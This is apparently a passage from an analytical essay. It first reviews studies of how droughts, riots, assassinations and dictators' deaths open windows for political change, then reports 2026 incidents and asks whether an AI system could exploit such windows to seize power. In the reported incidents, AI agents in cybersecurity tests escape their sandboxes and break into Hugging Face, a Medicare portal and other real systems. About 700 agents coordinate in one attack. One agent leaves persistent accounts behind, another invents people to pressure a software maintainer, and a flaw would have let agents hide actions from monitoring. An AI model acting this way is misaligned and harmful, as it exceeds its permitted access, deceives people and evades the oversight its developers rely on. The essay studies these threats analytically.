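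The estimated effect of dry years on the risk of coups against democratic governments is close to zero, but it rests on only 255 country-years. A 10 per cent shortfall in rain could have raised or lowered the yearly risk by about two percentage points without the study detecting it.

#### Whether the reforms last

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also predicts that the new institutions will outlast the bad year. Brückner and Ciccone did not test this prediction, but Ciccone and Ismailov did in *Rainfall, Agricultural Output and Persistent Democratization*, using data from 1945 onward for the most agricultural fifth of the world's countries. They found that harvests recovered but the increase in democracy persisted. Of these studies, theirs most directly supports the idea that a group can turn brief strength into a lasting institution.

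Ciccone and Ismailov also found that very wet years, which damage crops too, made transitions more likely. This counts against one alternative explanation of the African results, that flooded roads stop people from organising against the government. If that were the main effect of rain, the wettest years should have brought fewer transitions. The finding does not rule out another possibility that Brückner and Ciccone raise, that droughts drive young men from the countryside into the cities, where they can organise more easily.

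#### Doubts about the rainfall results

In *Economic Shocks and Democratization in Africa*, Barron, Miguel and Satyanath (2014) re-examined the original finding and concluded that it does not survive several sensible robustness checks.

Brückner and Ciccone give some reasons for caution in their own paper. When they used rainfall estimates from ground stations alone, they found no significant effect of rain on income for 1980 to 2004. They attribute this to the loss of stations, whose average number per country fell from 40 in the 1960s to 8 after 2000, and prefer data that also draw on satellites. They also report that if they use the change in rainfall since the previous year, the effect on democracy can disappear or even reverse, depending on how democracy is measured.

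Economists had already argued about that choice in research on civil war. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Ciccone criticised an influential study that linked conflict to year-to-year falls in rainfall. Miguel and Satyanath replied that he had reproduced their results and was objecting only to the form of the statistical model. The level of rainfall seems the better measure for a theory about hard times, because a normal year after a very wet one shows a large fall even though farmers may have a good harvest. Still, a finding that depends this much on how researchers define a shock deserves only moderate confidence. Ciccone and Ismailov's later study used six measures of democracy and a larger sample, but it isn't an independent replication because Ciccone worked on both studies.

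### Droughts, riots and concessions

Aidt and Leon (2014), in *The Democratic Window of Opportunity*, looked for evidence that drought led to democracy because unrest threatened rulers, which a link between drought and democracy would not show on its own. They studied 41 sub-Saharan countries between 1990 and 2007, counting a drought whenever a country's rainfall was in the lowest fifth and measuring unrest by the total days of protests, strikes and riots each year. A drought increased this total by almost half. They estimate that the extra unrest added 16.7 percentage points to the chance that a political transition would begin, which averaged 5.7 per cent a year.

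Aidt and Leon then read about each of the 43 transitions in their data, 36 of which were towards democracy. In 28 of the 43, the government had made democratic concessions. When they counted only those 28 as transitions, the results were similar or slightly stronger, which suggests that coups and ordinary elections did not produce the pattern.

The estimate of 16.7 points is probably too high. By definition, about one year in five is a drought year. If each drought added 16.7 points, droughts would account for about 3.3 of the 5.7 points in the average yearly rate, or nearly 60 per cent of all transitions. That share is hard to believe for a period when the Cold War had just ended and foreign donors were pressing African governments to hold elections. The statistical link between drought and riots is also weak by the usual standards, so the size of any effect estimated from it is uncertain.

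Aidt and Leon's explanation also conflicts with Brückner and Ciccone's. Aidt and Leon held measured economic growth constant in some tests and still found a positive effect of riots, though not always a significant one. They suggest that drought affects people in ways that official income figures miss, such as by pushing them off the land. If so, Brückner and Ciccone's estimate for recessions attributes to income some effects that drought had in other ways. This dispute doesn't affect their estimate for rainfall, which describes what follows a dry year, whatever the reason.

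A concession may also not change who holds power. In Togo, months of riots and strikes led President Gnassingbé Eyadéma to legalise opposition parties in April 1991 and to accept a national conference that July. He agreed to hold a presidential election but stayed in office until then. The opposition feared fraud and boycotted the election, which he won with 96 per cent of the vote. The protesters had used their window to win formal rights, but Eyadéma kept enough de facto power to make those rights worth little.

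### Assassination attempts that killed or missed

In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall about 13 minutes before a bomb went off there. He had left early to catch a train because bad weather prevented him from flying back to Berlin. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) uses accidents of this kind as a natural experiment. Assassins choose when to strike, often during a war or crisis, but once they have fired the gun or set off the bomb, chance largely determines whether the leader dies. Countries where the attempt failed can therefore show what would have happened if the leader had lived in countries where it succeeded.

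Jones and Olken searched newspaper archives for attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004 and found 298, of which 59 killed the leader. They left out coups, in which the attackers wanted power for themselves. Their main comparison uses the 251 attempts in which the attacker used the weapon. They checked eight characteristics, including war, type of government and the leader's age and time in office. Only population differed significantly between the countries whose leaders died and those whose leaders survived.

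Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an assassin killed an autocrat than after an attempt failed. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow the country's rules. The gap in democracy lasted at least ten years but had shrunk considerably after twenty. Killing a democratic leader had no measurable effect on institutions, presumably because a democracy depends less on any one person.

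To check whether the 13-point difference came from surviving dictators tightening their control, Jones and Olken compared both successful and failed attempts with similar years in which nobody attacked the leader. Most of the difference came from the deaths. Failed attempts lowered the chance of democracy by about one point, which could be random variation. Because only about a quarter of attempts succeed, an attempt on an autocrat raises the chance of democracy by about three points on average, much less than a successful attempt does.

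The evidence from assassinations is about sudden vacancies at tense moments, since leaders face more than twice the usual risk of attack during a war. Jones and Olken also examined natural and accidental deaths, which can come at any time. These deaths raised the chance of institutional change much less than assassinations did, and only under the most extreme autocrats.

### Dictators who die of natural causes

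The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012 (Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, 2016). They count a regime as intact if the same group still governs under the same basic rules.

| | After a natural death in office | After other exits, such as coups, revolts and term limits |
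|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |

About ten of the 79 regimes had fallen by the following year. Roughly seven of these gave way to another dictatorship and three to a democracy. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, the constitution named the chairman of the Senate as his temporary successor, but the prime minister took over instead and the system carried on. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute such calm to the interests of the people around the dictator, who had chosen to support him until his death and could all lose their privileges if they fought openly over the succession. Kendall-Taylor concludes in *When Dictators Die* that death in office, unlike most changes of leader, does not create an opportunity for regime change.

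This conclusion is a little too strong. The comparison with other exits understates the effect of a death, because a revolt or coup that removes a leader often brings down the regime too. A better comparison would be with years in which a similar dictator stayed alive. If such regimes normally had, say, a 5 per cent chance of falling in any year, the 13 per cent that fell by the year after a death would be more than twice the usual rate, although the great majority survived. Over five years, 23 per cent would have fallen without a death, almost the same as the 24 per cent that fell after one. On these hypothetical figures, a leader's death would mostly hasten collapses that would have happened anyway.

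The autocrats who died in office had also ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways. A dictator has to keep power for a long time to die of old age in office, so these regimes were probably more stable than most, even if illness may have determined the month of the death. Of the regimes without a strong party or army behind them, 22 per cent collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Guinea's ruling party had governed since independence and still fell in 1984, when President Sékou Touré died during heart surgery and the army seized power before the party had settled on a successor.

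### How large the effect of timing is

Most of these studies measure changes in institutions, and democratic reform usually spreads power instead of concentrating it. The figures on coups are more relevant to an actor who wants to seize power, and they are less encouraging. Coups followed only 6 per cent of dictators' natural deaths. Dry years had no clear effect on coups, although the coup regressions find slightly more attempts after slow growth.

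Most of the openings were also mild. A 10 per cent shortfall in rain reduced the average African country's income by less than 1 per cent, a much smaller shock than Russia's collapse in 1917. A collapse like that could have a far larger effect, though not necessarily in proportion to the damage, because governments respond to serious threats. These studies are credible because the openings were random, but that also means few people could prepare for them. An actor that had planned for years to exploit the next crisis might do better than the average opposition.

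Despite these differences, none of the studies suggests that an opening made political change more likely than not. The estimated increase in the chance of a transition to democracy ranges from about one percentage point after a modest shortfall in rain to 13 percentage points after the assassination of an autocrat. Even the estimates for droughts and recessions, which are probably too high, would leave the chance of a transition below one in three. An increase of this size can still multiply a small chance several times. The effect also depends heavily on how power was organized before the opening, since a leader's death mattered much more where power rested on one person than where a party, an army or an elected government could carry on without him.

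## What deployed and tested AI systems show

The record of deployed and tested AI systems shows how much access people give AI agents, what some agents have done with access nobody meant them to have, and how quickly people have taken access away. It can't show how often an AI system would succeed at seizing political power in a crisis, because none has done so and nobody has documented a serious attempt.

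### How much access people give AI agents

Users tend to give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied its programming agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent among users who had completed several hundred sessions. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was fairly steady across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from growing trust and not only from better models. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still watching it.

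In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, 23 per cent of respondents said their organisations were expanding their use of AI agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39 per cent said theirs were experimenting with them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents for the *2025 AI Agent Index* and classed 13 as highly autonomous. They found published safety tests of agent behaviour for only four of the 13.

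These figures measure how freely agents act, but not how long their permissions last. A programmer does not create a standing affordance by approving everything in advance for one afternoon, but does by leaving a cloud password in the agent's settings. There are few comparable figures on such credentials.

The number of agents matters as well as the access each one has. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's search for past misbehaviour covered billions of training and test runs. If one run in a million goes badly wrong, a billion runs will include about a thousand bad ones, even without a crisis.

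### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2026 that AI agents had acted against real organisations while working on tasks set by people. Most of the agents were taking cybersecurity tests that required them to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. The testers had left out many of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

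| Incident | How the agents got access | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | AISI granted internet access | Unsanctioned actions from 25 to 28 July | A security alert |
| Anthropic's tests | An error left internet access open | From April or earlier to 23 July | A review of past tests |
| OpenAI's tests and training | Agents got onto the internet without authorisation | 26 May to 19 July, with an interruption | A security alert |
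| Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents broke in | About 10 to 13 July | Many of the agents' runs ended |
| Medicare statistics portal | An OpenAI agent broke in | Early morning of 19 June; the weakness remained until 15 September | OpenAI reported the weakness, and officials took the portal offline |

#### Access that people granted

AISI gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 tests the institute ran on seven models. In 10 of the tests, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the task. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though in several cases only because an alert person prevented it.

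Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for the actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The models therefore behaved differently with the same access. However, the numbers are small, and most of the actions came from one connected series by a single agent.

The agents had internet access but no permission to use it against real people. However, nobody had explicitly told them to leave real people alone, and errors in some tasks implied that there was no legitimate solution. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough as models improved. The same access had become more dangerous even though neither its terms nor the outside world had changed.

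One agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so some of its access outlasted its run even though nobody had decided to extend it.

#### Access left open by mistake

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside firm that helped run its tests left Anthropic's agents able to reach the internet. Like other configuration errors, this was a standing affordance. After OpenAI disclosed its own incident in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Many of the other runs may have had no working connection, so the rate among agents that could reach outside systems may be higher.

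Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They responded differently to signs that this was untrue:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but continued.
- Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was not. Malicious software that it published stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
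- The newest, an internal test model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

This might mean newer models behave better, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three separate incidents. Mythos 5's record in AISI's tests is another reason for caution.

#### Access gained without authorisation

OpenAI's agents got onto the internet themselves, from training and testing environments that the company meant to isolate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates their first access to 26 May. One internal team noticed it within days, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious it was. They rebuilt the affected service and revoked the agents' credentials, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July. A few days later, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data,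 and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the enormous record. They did not examine the break-in at OpenAI.

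The attack is a real example of the coordination Carlsmith describes. Together, the agents achieved things none could have managed alone, and they did not need a war or disaster as a signal to act. Some agents refused to take part, which suggests that even copies of one model will not always act together.

The Australian case involved one agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept a way to get back in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

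OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not write to the Australian government until 10 September. Information Age reports, from documents released to parliament, that the email went to a public inbox, where staff found it about a day and a half later. They took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

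Public knowledge of such incidents depends heavily on what developers look for and disclose. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an attack by its agents on a German wiki only after Reuters revealed it. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Windows or gaps in access control

All of these openings were gaps in access control. The United States was at war with Iran for much of the period, but none of the investigations links the war to the agents' success. No disaster or political crisis had weakened the defenders either. The agents could probably have done the same things a month earlier or later, as long as the gaps were there. The Medicare breach happened before dawn, but the hour probably didn't matter, because nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach for almost three months.

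The nearest thing to a window of opportunity was the period after more capable models arrived but before matching safeguards were in place. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but was not using it on these tests. The company says the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The period ended because OpenAI discovered the problem, and it might otherwise have lasted many months.

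The incidents are only weak evidence against the timing claim. The tests took place in similar conditions, so differences in the state of the world could have had little effect on the results. The agents were also trying to complete assigned tasks, not to take over a government, and a war would have done little to help with those tasks.

### The same model under different conditions

What a model can do also depends on its *harness*, the software that connects it to a task and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3, created by ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

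The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between steps and compress long conversations. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning effort the model used:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
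| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the effort makes a difference of up to 45 percentage points with the standard harness, but only about 3 with the harness that gives the model better memory. A tester who used only the standard harness would therefore greatly overestimate how much effort matters with better memory, which is the problem Lewontin described.

If capability means what a system can do when well elicited, 99.9 per cent is the better measure of Astra's capability at these games. The lower score shows what it can do with a weaker memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar, earlier finding with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An apparent jump in capability can thus come from a change in the harness people give a model. But results from games with fixed rules are little evidence of how much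 political power a better harness would give it.

A harness can also make harmful behaviour less likely. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. This effect is far larger than the timing effects in the coup and drought studies, but it applies to how often a model makes an attempt, not whether the attempt succeeds.

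### Withdrawing access

Developers and testers withdrew access quickly once they understood what had happened. AISI stopped all related tests within an hour of the alert and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the first day of its review, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also reports a temporary halt in training. OpenAI locked away the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that the company had also paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

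OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The models no longer had live internet access during training, but The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that they could practise on stored copies of web pages. This kept part of the benefit of internet access while removing much of the danger.

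These pauses show that companies can withdraw standing access even when that delays valuable work. But they were a fairly easy test, because the companies controlled the computers, no hospital or ministry depended on the agents, and customers could keep using OpenAI's released products.

Withdrawing an agent's access, for example by cancelling a credential, also gives little protection if the agent can regain it. OpenAI's agents regained internet access as soon as the company had rebuilt the affected service in July. OpenAI later set teams of agents to attack its new defences, and the agents found further ways out, which the company says it has fixed. METR and Redwood Research separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Neither organisation had verified OpenAI's fixes when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training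 after security overhaul* (2026) in October.

Detection took much longer than withdrawal, so it largely determined how long the agents kept their access. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet 54 days before the alert that exposed them. Suppose an agent keeps unauthorised access for 54 days on average, and a crisis large enough to help it comes once in ten years. Under the waiting model, the chance that it still has access when the next crisis begins is about 1.5 per cent. If detection took five years on average, the chance would be about 33 per cent. Faster detection therefore makes an agent less likely to have access when a crisis begins, even if nobody can predict the crisis.

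### War and the authority of AI systems

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented case of AI systems gaining influence in wartime. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. VOV reports in *Chiến sự Iran hé lộ vai trò mới của AI* that Maven, which included Claude, suggested and ranked targets. Planning that had taken days or weeks could happen almost in real time.

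The AI systems did not gain formal authority to order attacks. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said that people made the final decisions about what to strike and when. But 1,000 strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers shared the work and had probably approved some targets in advance, so each decision could take longer than that. Even so, critics at a hearing in Washington warned that targeting might move too fast for people to verify (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

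On the first day of the war, a strike hit a school in Minab. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* describes officials' accounts of what an unpublished Pentagon investigation found. An outdated database listed the site as a military facility, although an analyst had noticed changes there by 2019. Officials also cited hurried targeting and heavy reliance on AI. There is no evidence that an AI system chose the school without human involvement. People could still reject a target, but they had less time to find a reason to do so.

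The American military already had permission to use Maven before the war, and the war seems to have increased its reliance on that permission. Some of that reliance may last. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, June 2026) describes a tool that would use AI agents to speed up targeting further. But the armed forces were already automating targeting in peacetime, so it is hard to tell how much the war added.

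The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow the use of Claude for all lawful purposes, but the company wanted to keep limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then listed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and in late August a federal judge ruled the listing unlawful, as VOV reports. The Pentagon was asking for broader permission to use AI, so the listing is poor evidence that war makes governments more cautious about it.

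The responses to the war and to the agent incidents fit the prediction that people restrict AI when they blame it for a crisis and rely on it more when they want its help. They can also do both at once. Information Age reports that while OpenAI was restricting its agents, it was spending more than $500,000 a day using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour. No human team could have read that much in time, so OpenAI relied on other AI systems for important new work even in an emergency that AI agents had caused.
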